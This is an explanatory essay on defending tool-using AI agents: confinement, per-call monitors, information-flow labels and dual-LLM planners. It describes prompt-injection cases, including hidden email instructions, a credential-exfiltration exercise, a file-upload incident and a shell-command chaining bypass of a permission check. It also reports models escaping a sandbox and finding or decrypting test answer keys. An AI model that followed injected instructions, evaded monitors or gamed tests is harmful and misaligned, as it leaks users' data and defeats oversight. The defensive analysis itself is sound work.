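# Should an AI Agent's Safety Rest on What It May Do or on What It Can See?

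## What are the three ways to keep a tool-using model from doing harm?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, choosing one operation after another until it has finished. It can read files, search a mailbox, run code or send a message. Companies now connect agents to mail, documents and payment systems, so an error that once produced a bad paragraph can now delete a record or leak a file. Engineers can reduce this risk in three ways. They can limit what the agent can see and access, check each operation before it runs, or train the model to decline harmful requests. Most products do some of each, but the people who build and study agents disagree about which to rely on most.

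A program called the runtime sends the model a text, called the context, containing the user's request, a description of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. (The context window is the most text the model can take in at once.) The model replies with ordinary prose or with a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation. The runtime parses the reply and runs any requested tool with the arguments the model supplied. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) notes that these arguments may include recipients, web addresses and file identifiers. The runtime then adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model can request an action on a file or mail server, but only the runtime can carry it out.

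Suppose an office assistant of this kind has access to an employee's mail, a shared drive containing order files and an HR folder with salaries, and a send-email tool that accepts any address. A supplier writes to ask about a delivery date, and the employee tells the assistant to answer. If all goes well, the assistant finds the message, opens the order file and sends a two-line reply. Its authorised scope is what the task entitles it to use, which is one mail thread, one order file and one recipient. Its reachable scope is the whole mailbox, the whole drive and every email address. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make the same distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and the operations its user has authorised. Everything that can go wrong in this example involves the assistant using something it can reach but is not authorised to use.

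### Where the harm comes from

Suppose the supplier's message contains a line in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to attach the salary list to its reply. The employee never sees the line, but the assistant reads it because the runtime pastes the message into the same context as the employee's request. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic failure as treating what a tool returns as a trusted instruction. *AIRGuard* (2026) states the rule that injection breaks: "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." The assistant may use the supplier's email to learn which order the question concerns, but not to decide which files leave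 the company. A human clerk would see the difference at once, but the model receives the email and the employee's request through one channel.

Injection is only one source of risk. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), an engineering account by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts the risks to agents by whether they come from the user, the model or an outside attacker.

A user can do damage through malice or carelessness. An employee might ask the assistant for colleagues' salaries, or hurriedly tell it to send the supplier everything on the order, including internal cost calculations.

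Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody requested. The assistant might look in the HR folder to find out when the purchasing manager is back, and then tell the supplier about the manager's surgery. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) to complete a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Better models may not solve this problem. Anthropic has observed that they make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding routes around restrictions, including routes nobody thought to forbid.

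Outside attackers use injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model. They can also trick the user into giving the agent harmful instructions. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and post them to an external address. The agent sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs.

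Security engineers call this a direct prompt injection, since the hostile text arrives through the user rather than through a document or a web page. Defences that check who gave the instruction have trouble with this case, because the instruction came from the user, who is entitled to give instructions. Anthropic comments that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. Limits on what the agent can reach do not depend on who gave the instruction, because the agent cannot leak credentials that never enter its environment.

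### Inputs, outputs and the function between them

The view *v* is everything that enters the model's context, together with the tools it can call. The action *a* is the agent's next output, either a tool call or a final answer. The model is a function *f*, and each pass through the loop computes *a* = *f*(*v*). (Models usually pick their words with some randomness, which can be treated as a second argument to *f*.) An engineer who wants to prevent a bad action can change *v*, change *f*, or intercept *a*.

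- Visibility-based confinement shrinks *v*: the runtime gives the assistant the supplier's thread and the order folder, and no tool it holds can open the HR folder.
- An action-level policy check filters *a*: a program outside the model lets the send-email tool run only if the recipient is the supplier's address on file.
- Trained refusal replaces *f* with a different function: the developer trains the model so that, when a line in an email demands the salary list, it declines.

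*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives a formal version of this picture. Each agent has a role, which determines the slice of the world's state it receives. If two states of the world yield the same slice, the agent produces the same output in both, given the same random draws. The proof takes one line because the paper defines an agent as a function of its slice; the hard part is building a system that fits the definition. A companion result is that calling an agent does not by itself change the world. The agent's output is a proposal until another component carries it out, and a policy check runs before that happens.

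Confinement and checks overlap somewhat, because opening a file is an action whose result becomes part of what the agent sees next. A check that blocks the assistant from opening the HR folder also keeps salaries out of its context. It is more useful to distinguish the two by timing, since confinement settles in advance what is available to the agent, while a check allows or blocks each call as it comes. Zhou and Zhang add that the two should be kept separate in design because permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it. If an assistant is allowed to read a contract, mailing it to anyone still requires a separate decision.

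A human who clicks "allow" or "deny" is also a check on actions. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. A written policy is a check on actions if a separate program enforces it. If the policy is only plain English in the model's own context, its force depends entirely on how the model responds to it, so it belongs in the same category as training.

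### Older ideas behind the dispute

Computer security researchers worked on much of this problem long before language models existed. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, two of which recur in nearly everything written on agents since. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, with no exceptions for start-up, recovery or maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and the same concern applies directly to the "always allow" button.

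(Their glossary uses the word "confinement" for something else: letting a borrowed program have data while making sure that it cannot release the data. Visibility-based confinement is blunter. The program does not get the data.)

Both principles are hard to apply to agents. A conventional program has a fixed list of operations, so an administrator can work out what it needs. An agent chooses its own steps and may discover halfway through a task that it needs another file. Zhou and Zhang point out that different plans for the same task require different permissions, so the minimum is not settled until the agent has chosen a plan. In practice, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the current task calls for them. Complete mediation is also difficult because it requires a reliable way to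 identify the source of every request. The mail server can establish that the assistant sent the request, but not whether the employee's sentence or the supplier's hidden line caused the assistant to send it.

That last difficulty is called the confused deputy problem, after a story about the computing company Tymshare in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The compiler had used its own permission to overwrite a file for a user who had no right to do so. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters and carries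 some authority from each", and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using.

Hardy considered having the compiler check file names before writing but rejected the idea because the list of sensitive files would keep growing. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. This changes what the program holds and makes checking each request largely unnecessary. One can read the argument between confinement and action checks as a debate over the same choice Hardy faced.

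Recent work applies the idea to agents in two slightly different senses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy attack as one in which an agent accesses something that it is permitted to access but the user is not. In the paper's example, a user without access to the HR database asks an agent with administrative rights to show all salaries. This definition covers the curious employee but not the supplier, who is not an authenticated user of the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the wider sense. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, text in one message requests a payment, and the agent passes the job to a second agent without passing on the restriction to reading. Every component after the first mistake behaves correctly, and the payment tool pays because it receives a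 valid credential.

The debate's other source is the literature on machines much more capable than people. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the ways to control such a system into two families, capability control and motivation selection. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 13* describes capability control as limiting what the AI can do. Capability control includes boxing, which reduces contact between the AI and the outside world, and stunting, which limits the AI's faculties or its information. The companion guide *Superintelligence 14* covers motivation selection, which shapes the AI's goals. In the notation above, motivation selection works on *f*, and capability control covers both *v* and *a*.

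Bostrom's division therefore does not settle whether to restrict inputs or outputs, but *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a related paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares the two for a superintelligent system that only answers questions. It rates narrowing the system's output, for instance to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", as very useful. It rates restricting the input as much less useful, because such a system could deduce a great deal from whatever it received. An office assistant is far from superintelligent, and its employer mostly wants to protect particular files, but this objection to withholding information predates the products that now rely on doing so.

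### Which layer has to hold?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make the most forceful case against relying on training. They argue that refusal suits a chatbot because harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, whereas the harm in an action depends on the relation between the authority the action exercises, auth(*a*), and the authority the user granted, *A*. An action oversteps when auth(*a*) is not contained in *A*, and Li and Zhao hold that *A* is missing from the text the model reads. They conclude that a mechanism outside the model must enforce least privilege, and they even present this as a reason to remove defences inside it.

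The premise is too strong. A competent model can infer a good deal about *A* from "Answer the supplier", including that salaries are not part of it. The sentence doesn't set an exact boundary, but a model that usually guesses the boundary correctly is worth having. The argument does show why a guess should not be the last line of defence.

Industry practice fits that weaker conclusion. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found configurable limits on scope in 16, runtime approval of actions in 15 and written policies in 14. The figure for policies overstates the use of outside checks, since many of those policies are plain-language files that the agent itself interprets. They found no system that trusted a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. *SoK* (2026),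 a survey of the attack surface of agentic AI, recommends treating the model as an "untrusted planner" whose proposals must pass through explicit policies and isolation. Anthropic's rule is to design containment first and steer the model's behaviour second, because model-level defences are probabilistic and sometimes fail, while a deterministic boundary enforces the same rule every time.

However, "containment" in Anthropic's sense covers both limits on what an agent can see and limits on what it can send out. In the credentials exercise, a boundary on the file system would have kept the credentials out of the agent's view, and a control on outgoing traffic would have blocked the attempt to post them. Either would have been enough. In another incident, a file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. The desktop agent Claude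 Cowork followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The filter on outgoing traffic allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. The limit on what the agent could see capped the loss, since the agent could reach little on the machine besides the workspace folder.

Suppose *f* could be any function, including the one an attacker would choose. Training then can't be relied on, and the question is whether the limits on *v* or the limits on *a* still prevent the forbidden result. For the assistant answering a supplier, hiding the HR folder looks like the obvious choice. But an assistant that prepares the payroll has to see the salaries, so only the check on outgoing mail can keep them from the supplier.

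## How does hiding things from an agent work, and what does it guarantee?

An assistant that replies to suppliers can do its job without seeing salaries. Engineers can hide such information from it by filtering data, keeping keys and files out of its reach, withholding tools, or stopping the model that plans the work from reading any outside text. One inequality describes what all these methods can achieve.

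### The guarantee

Let *H* be a fact hidden from the agent, such as whether the company plans to fire its purchasing manager. Let *V* be everything the agent sees during a run and *A* everything it does. The model computes *A* from *V*, so if two worlds differ in *H* but give the agent the same *V*, it behaves the same way in both, apart from chance.

Often the view gives a hint about *H*, and then the guarantee becomes a matter of degree. The mutual information I(*X*;*Y*) measures, in bits, how much learning *Y* reduces one's uncertainty about *X*. If *H* can affect *A* only through *V*, then

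I(*H*;*A*) ≤ I(*H*;*V*).

This is the data-processing inequality. Processing the view can't add information about *H* that the view lacked. Suppose the dismissal is as likely as not, so that *H* has an entropy of one bit. If the view is the same either way, the right-hand side is zero and the agent's emails carry no information about the dismissal. If the view includes a calendar entry that points to the right answer three times out of four, the right-hand side is about 0.19 bits, and the agent's actions can't carry more than that, however capable the model or persuasive the attacker.

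The inequality assumes that *V* includes every input, and it is easy to miss some. The agent may have learned the hidden fact from its training data or from notes it saved last week. Another agent may mention it. An error message may include the name of a file that the agent failed to open. The agent also chooses its own next steps, so an administrator has to count everything it could fetch during the run as well as what it receives at the start. Even if the administrator counts every input, I(*H*;*V*) may be well above zero, because the permitted files may be evidence about the forbidden ones.

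*AgentSecBench* (2026) proves a version of the inequality for a filter that removes data before the model generates anything. It adds that an instruction in the prompt generally gives no such guarantee, because the secret remains in the model's input. Telling the assistant to keep the salaries confidential changes how it is likely to behave but does not change I(*H*;*V*).

Computer security has a stricter standard called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. A system meets it if changing the secret changes nothing that an outsider can observe. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence for tool-using agents, uses the probabilistic version as a point of comparison but doesn't claim to meet it. The defender in *PACE* sees only the agent's proposed calls and their results. It can't look inside a tool or list every text that might reach the model, and the same tool description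 can lead to different behaviour in different contexts. The guarantee is therefore easiest to get where an engineer can list all the inputs, and much harder to get for an agent that browses the web and has a long memory.

### Out of reach, or only off the menu

A tool that has been removed from the list the model reads can still run if the model calls it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) contrasts two ways to restrict tools. In one, a system message lists the tools that the agent may use and forbids all others "regardless of how the task is framed", which relies on the model's training. In the other, a proxy between the agent and the tools enforces the restriction.

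*Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that controls both which tools an agent sees and which it can use. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway returns only those that the caller's identity permits. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway works out the permitted set again and refuses any call outside it. The second check is necessary because a model can name a tool that was never on its list. The name may come from its training data or from an email containing injected instructions.

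Removing a tool also does little if another tool has the same effect. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) sorted the tools of one coding session into ten classes of effect. In five of those classes, deleting the named tools left the effect available through the shell, which can run almost any program. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes the opposite case in Gemini's Plan mode, where the shell itself is not among the tools the software can run. A policy may still return "ask the user" for a shell command, but there is no command to approve, and the agent has no other way to delete a file.

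*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents restrain themselves when they can reach more data than a task needs. It uses 1,182 cases across 16 domains, including healthcare, finance and government, and none involves an attacker. For each case, the researchers fixed in advance the smallest set of data the task needs and made sure the agent could finish using only that set. In one case, the agent needs two laboratory values from a patient's record. It can request those two fields or use a wildcard that returns the whole record, including the patient's national identity number and home address.

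All ten models sometimes took more than they needed, from 6.8% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, which completed only about half its tasks, to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers then explicitly told five of the models which kinds of data to leave alone. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 20.6% to 11.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.2% to 36.5%. With the instruction, the five models' rates were between 57% and 76% of what they had been.

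Agents also tend to disclose data that has entered their context. After each task, Zhang and colleagues switched off the tools and asked the agent a question about the sensitive item. When GPT-5.1 had read something out of scope, it kept the protected facts out of both its task answer and its reply to this question only 18.5% of the time. Confidentiality labels inside the data did not reliably prevent disclosure. Five of the ten agents disclosed more in labelled cases than in unlabelled ones, by at least three percentage points, but the two groups contained different cases, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

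The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may show more restraint. But a database that can return only the two laboratory values keeps the address from any model that queries it. Zhang and colleagues recommend such interfaces, and say that the workflow's owner and a privacy reviewer should set the boundary, not the agent.

### Filtering the data

Hiding data from an agent requires deciding which data its task needs. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) assigns that decision to a second language model. The paper's personal agent holds a profile of 26 facts about its user, from favourite food to social security number, and answers questions from a third party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. In the ordinary design, the model sees the whole profile and judges each question as it comes, so an attacker can invent circumstances that make sharing the data seem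 appropriate. In one successful attack, the third party claimed that aliens were invading and that it needed the user's age to save the Earth.

AirGapAgent splits the work between two models. Before the third party has sent anything, one model reads the user's task and profile and selects the relevant facts. The other model holds the conversation and sees only those facts. The third party can still mislead the second model, but it can't affect a selection that is already complete. If the third party needs another fact, the request goes to the user.

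With Gemini Ultra, the ordinary agent protected 94% of the private facts against plain questions and 45% against the attack. The split agent protected 97% in both conditions. However, it shared only 89% of the facts the task called for, compared with 99% for the ordinary agent. With GPT-4, the split agent's protection fell from 97% to 87% under attack. The selecting model had passed some private facts to the second model, which stopped withholding them under attack.

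The filter is therefore the weak point. In a larger test, it passed on the user's exercise hours in 60% of the cases where they were private. When the researchers described the task only by its general domain, such as "recommend" instead of "recommend a film for tonight", average protection fell from 97% to 69% even without an attack. Some facts also reveal others. For example, an email address of the form firstname.lastname reveals a name that the filter removed. The inequality still holds in all these cases, but it applies to the view the filter actually produced, mistakes included.

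A newer system filters what an agent sees on a screen. Agents that operate applications often receive the accessibility tree, a structured description of every button, text field and notification, which was designed for assistive software. If the task is to reply to an email, the tree may also contain a login code from a notification in the corner. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, put a small model on the user's own device to clean the tree before it goes to a remote agent. The model gives each element a sensitivity score *s* and a necessity score *n*, both from 0 to 10, and a fixed rule does the rest:

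- if *n* is below 1, remove the element;
- if *n* is at least 1 and *s* is at least 5, keep the element but replace its sensitive content with a placeholder;
- otherwise, keep it unchanged.

Yu and colleagues want to minimise the mutual information between the view and the data that should stay private, provided that the task still succeeds. They can't measure that quantity directly, so they train the model on the two scores instead.

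On 662 test combinations of screen and task, the filter cut the leakage of irrelevant sensitive content to 10.1% of its level on the full screen and kept 99.3% of the buttons and input fields that the tasks needed. When general-purpose models did the same scoring, leakage was between 19% and 31%, and it was highest with the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. Using placeholders was better than deleting the elements outright, which lowered leakage only slightly further, to 9.9%, and kept only 96.5% of the needed buttons and fields.

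These figures count the elements that survive the filter, a proxy for whether an agent could finish the job. The researchers also planted the sensitive items themselves. Their threat model covers a remote server that follows the rules but collects whatever it receives, and excludes prompt injection and the gradual build-up of information over many screens. *PlanTwin* (2026), a paper on cloud-based planners, adds that replacing data with abstractions doesn't by itself make an observation private, because the abstract version may still support inferences.

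### Keeping keys and files elsewhere

A filter has to judge every item correctly, so where the task allows, it is simpler to run the agent where it can't reach the sensitive data at all. The assistant's runtime can mount the order folder and leave the HR folder on another machine. The runtime can also hold the mail server password, so that the send-email tool logs in without the model ever seeing the password.

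Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain why this works. They defend object capabilities, a strict version of the tokens that Hardy wanted to give the compiler. In such a system, a program can act on an object only if it holds a reference to it, and can pass references only to programs it already holds references to. For example, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she holds references to both of them. So if no chain of references connects a group of programs to the HR folder, the programs can't create one, even by working together.

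Most agents work differently. Suppose the assistant's file tool accepts any path as text and opens it with the employee's permissions. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning that a program uses a permission without selecting it. The supplier's hidden line then only has to contain the path to the salary list. In an object-capability system, the same line would achieve nothing, because knowing a file's name doesn't let the assistant open it.

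An access token in a language model's context is a string that the model can copy into an email. Some older systems also represented capabilities as strings of bits, and Miller and colleagues concede that confinement fails in any system that can't distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data. The runtime should therefore keep the real token and give the model a label, such as "order folder", that has no meaning elsewhere. This protects the token from theft, but the model can still misuse the folder through the tool.

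Miller and colleagues also explain how to take a capability back, which critics had said was impossible. Alice can give Bob a reference to a forwarder, which passes his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Switching it off ends Bob's access but doesn't erase what he has learned. Similarly, an agent that loses access to a folder may still have its contents in its context or saved notes.

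Sometimes an agent needs both private data and the internet. *L3M* (2026) divides such a job between two agents. The private agent can read a project's source code but has no network connection. The researcher has a connection but can't see the project, and the two communicate only by mail. Let *S* be the source code, *M* everything the private agent mails, *E* everything the researcher sends out and *Z* the public inputs. If the private agent's mail always has a fixed size of *k* bytes, then

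I(*S*;*E* | *Z*) ≤ I(*S*;*M* | *Z*) ≤ H(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

H(*M* | *Z*) is the entropy of the mail given the public inputs, which is the most information the mail could carry. The H here stands for entropy, not the hidden fact *H*. The fixed size matters because the length of a message can itself carry information. The paper's sample question, "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods", is 49 bytes long, so it can reveal at most 392 bits about the project, however much the researcher then downloads or sends.

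A limit on how much data can leak protects large secrets well but small ones badly. A limit far too small for a codebase can still let out three 128-bit encryption keys. It would also do little for an assistant that handles payroll, because any salary up to 131,000 fits into 17 bits.

The same division can separate one secret from another. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, a system for reporting security flaws gives its patch-tracking agent information on only one flaw, so the agent can't tell one software maker about a flaw in another's product. To decide on these divisions, the designer lists what each process has to read or write, groups the processes whose lists largely overlap, and creates one role for each group. If a role has access to data that its processes don't need, the designer divides it further.

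### Withholding tools until they are authorised

An agent may not need a tool until late in a task. The assistant eventually needs to send an email, but not while it is still searching for the supplier's message. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which determines before every step which tools the agent can call.

Each tool has a written contract. It lists the facts that must hold before the tool can run, the facts that the tool establishes, its risk level *ρ* and a set *α* of authorisation facts. Reading and searching are low risk, reversible changes are medium, and sending, deleting and paying are high. The state *s* is the set of facts established so far. RACG looks for a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal and takes the set *F* of tools on that path that could run next. From these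 it exposes

{ *t* in *F* : *ρ*(*t*) is low, or *α*(*t*) ⊆ *s* }.

A tool becomes visible if it is the next useful step and is either low risk or fully authorised. The send-email tool requires the fact "recipient confirmed", so it stays hidden until an earlier step has established that fact. If the employee only wants a summary of the message, sending is never a step towards the goal, so the tool never appears. When authorisation is missing, RACG offers the least risky tool that could establish it. If no tool can, RACG withholds the risky action and requests outside help.

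The method depends on who may set "recipient confirmed". Iyer and Babu divide facts into trusted and untrusted ones and require every authorisation fact to be trusted. A trusted fact may come only from a user's confirmation, a verification tool or a check by the system itself, not from a tool that copies or summarises outside content. A line in the supplier's email stating that the recipient has been confirmed therefore doesn't count as confirmation.

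RACG also has to choose between paths. It gives each path the score

(sum of step costs) + *λ* × (sum of risk penalties),

and picks the lowest. Each step costs 1, and the penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. Suppose the agent can reach its goal with one high-risk step or with six safe ones. The shortcut scores 1 + 4*λ* and the safe route scores 6, so the two are equal at *λ* = 5/4 = 1.25. Above that value RACG takes the safe route. At the default, *λ* = 2, the shortcut scores 9.

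Iyer and Babu tested the method on a simulated office with 100 tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before it was authorised. They paired each of these tasks with three differently worded injections, for 240 attacks in total. The first agent was a simple program that followed an injection whenever the requested tool was visible.

| Which tools the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
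|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next useful step, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| RACG, *λ* = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| RACG, *λ* = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

In Iyer and Babu's results, *λ* affected only success, although they present it as controlling a trade-off between safety and success. The authorisation rule blocked every injection at every setting. With a low *λ*, RACG completed fewer tasks because it chose the risky shortcut, was blocked and stopped.

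They then replaced the simple program with seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. For every model, injections succeeded in 25% of trials when the filter ignored risk and in none under RACG. The 25% matches the share of tasks that Iyer and Babu had built with a risky shortcut (20 of 80), and their software forced the models to pick a tool wherever the interface allowed it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the models resist injection. The zeros do support the narrower claim that a model can't use a tool hidden from it, provided that the runtime rejects calls to tools outside the visible set.

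When Iyer and Babu let the injections write authorisation facts into the state, the injections' success rate under RACG rose from zero to 25%, the same rate as without the authorisation rule. The defence against injection had therefore depended entirely on where those facts came from.

Some of the authorisations in the test are also rather easy to obtain. Reading an email counts as a trusted step that can set "recipient confirmed", based on verified metadata, and even "deletion approved". When the assistant opens the supplier's message and the sender's address checks out, the send-email tool appears just as the hidden line enters the context, asking for the salary list as an attachment. RACG doesn't prevent the assistant from sending it, and Iyer and Babu say that bad arguments to an authorised tool are outside what RACG covers. Keeping the HR folder out of the assistant's reach would prevent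 the leak.

### A planner that never reads the mail

The inequality also applies when *H* is an attacker's instruction instead of a secret. If the instruction never reaches the model that chooses the tool calls, the choice can't depend on it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a design based on this idea.

The design uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside content. The quarantined model reads outside content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the result as $VAR2 and reports to the privileged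 model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. An injected instruction can corrupt the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call.

Willison's one exception is that the quarantined model may return a label from a fixed list if the controller can verify that the label is on the list. A label from a list of four gives the privileged model at most two bits of information about the email. An attacker may still control which label the quarantined model returns, so the designer has to make sure that every label leads to a harmless action.

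The drawback is that the planner can't respond to what it hasn't read. If the supplier's email contains two questions, or calls for a different file, the planner can learn this only through such labels. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" for several reasons. It makes the software more complicated, and a single mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model destroys the protection. A corrupted summary can include a request for the user to copy an encoded block of private text into a website. And a user who pastes hostile text into the request gives it straight to the privileged model, much as the employee did in Anthropic's credentials exercise.

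An attacker can also tamper with the values that the planner handles without seeing. In an example that Willison discusses, the user wants to send a client a requested document, and the quarantined model extracts the document's name and the client's address from untrusted text. The planner then tells the controller to send the document to that address, using variables in place of both values. If an attacker has planted a false address, the document goes to the wrong person even though the plan hasn't changed. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, keeps the planner separate from the quarantined model and adds checks on the data that flows into each tool call.

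## How do checks on each action work, and what can they not enforce?

An AI assistant that prepares the payroll has to read the salary list, so the company can't protect the list by hiding it from the assistant. The company can still put a program, called a reference monitor, between the model and its tools to check each tool call before it runs. The monitor works only if every call passes through it and the model can't alter it.

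### The path of a tool call

Suppose the assistant proposes to email the supplier with one attachment. Before the request reaches the mail server, the runtime gives the monitor the tool's name and exact arguments. The monitor then looks up the facts its policy needs, which may include who the recipient is, where the attachment came from, who may read it, what the assistant has already done and what the employee asked for. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person to decide. If the monitor blocks the call, the model usually receives the reason instead of a result and can try something else.

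A monitor has to check what a call will do as well as what the agent has already done. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checks only earlier reads would allow the call, because the agent had read nothing confidential before it. The paper's monitor works out what the agent would have read by the end of the call, and blocks the call. A second checkpoint examines the tool's actual result before it enters the model's context, because a tool may return something its description didn't mention.

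The decision itself can come from a fixed rule, from labels on the data, from another model or from a person.

### Fixed rules on arguments

If a rule lets the agent email only the supplier's address on file, nothing in the supplier's message can change that rule. But the rule doesn't restrict what the email contains, so the agent can still send the salary list to the supplier.

Rules are easiest to write for tools with a few well-defined arguments. They are much harder to write for shell commands, because many different commands can have the same effect. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, describe a fault that appeared in Claude Code in March 2026. When a line chained several commands with "&&", the software compared only the first with its list of forbidden commands. Even a check that compares every command correctly can miss a short Python program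 that opens a forbidden file, because it doesn't analyze what the Python code does.

Zhou and colleagues' own system, ELBA, makes the agent write its actions as Haskell programs. Haskell's type checker can reject a program before it runs if it could have effects the developer hasn't permitted. The language also enforces the object-capability idea. To open a file, the program needs a special value that stands for a permitted folder, and it can't create that value from text.

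### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it, then uses those labels to work out the label of anything derived from the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, describe two rules that use these labels:

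- The trust rule allows a consequential call, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- The confidentiality rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

Suppose an ordinary agent answers the supplier, and its model reads everything the agent fetches. The model's context then takes on the combined label of all the data in it.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
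|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for a reply | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone |
| The assistant opens the supplier's email | Untrusted; employee and supplier | Untrusted; employee and supplier |
| It opens the order file | Trusted; employee, sales staff and supplier | Untrusted; employee and supplier |
| It obeys the hidden line and opens the salary list | Trusted; HR staff | Untrusted; nobody |

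After the last step, the confidentiality rule blocks any email to the supplier, because nobody is allowed to read both the supplier's message and the salaries. The rule applies no matter how the model rewrites the figures, because the label depends on what the model has read.

Now suppose there is no hidden line and the assistant stops reading after the order file. The supplier is allowed to read everything in the context, so the confidentiality rule allows the reply. But the trust rule blocks it because the model wrote it after reading an outsider's text. If both rules apply, this assistant can't answer any email from outside the company.

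### A restricted planner with checks at the exit

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this problem by borrowing from Willison's dual-LLM pattern. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The reply to the supplier then goes as follows:

1. The planner fetches the email. It sees the sender's address, which the mail server has authenticated, but the subject and body go into variables.
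2. The quarantined model extracts the order number from the body. FIDES stores the number in another variable and marks it untrusted.
3. The planner opens the order file using that variable. The file's contents go into a variable too.
4. The quarantined model drafts a reply from the email and the file.
5. The planner calls the send-email tool with the sender's address and the variable that holds the draft.

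The policy requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allows the body to depend on untrusted text, so the monitor lets a legitimate reply through. If the hidden line makes the quarantined model return the path of the salary list instead of an order number, step 3 opens the wrong file. The draft then inherits the label "HR staff", and the monitor blocks step 5. An attacker can still corrupt the reply, for example by making it give the wrong delivery date.

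As in Willison's design, the quarantined model can give the planner a short answer, such as yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. FIDES includes the answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph. The planner can also read a variable in full, but the context then takes on the variable's label, which may block later calls.

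In CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system, a planner writes a complete program from the user's request, in a restricted form of Python, before the agent reads any data. An interpreter then runs the program. An email can influence which branch runs, but it can't add a step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and that a short policy function checks these records before each tool call. For example, a policy can let the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

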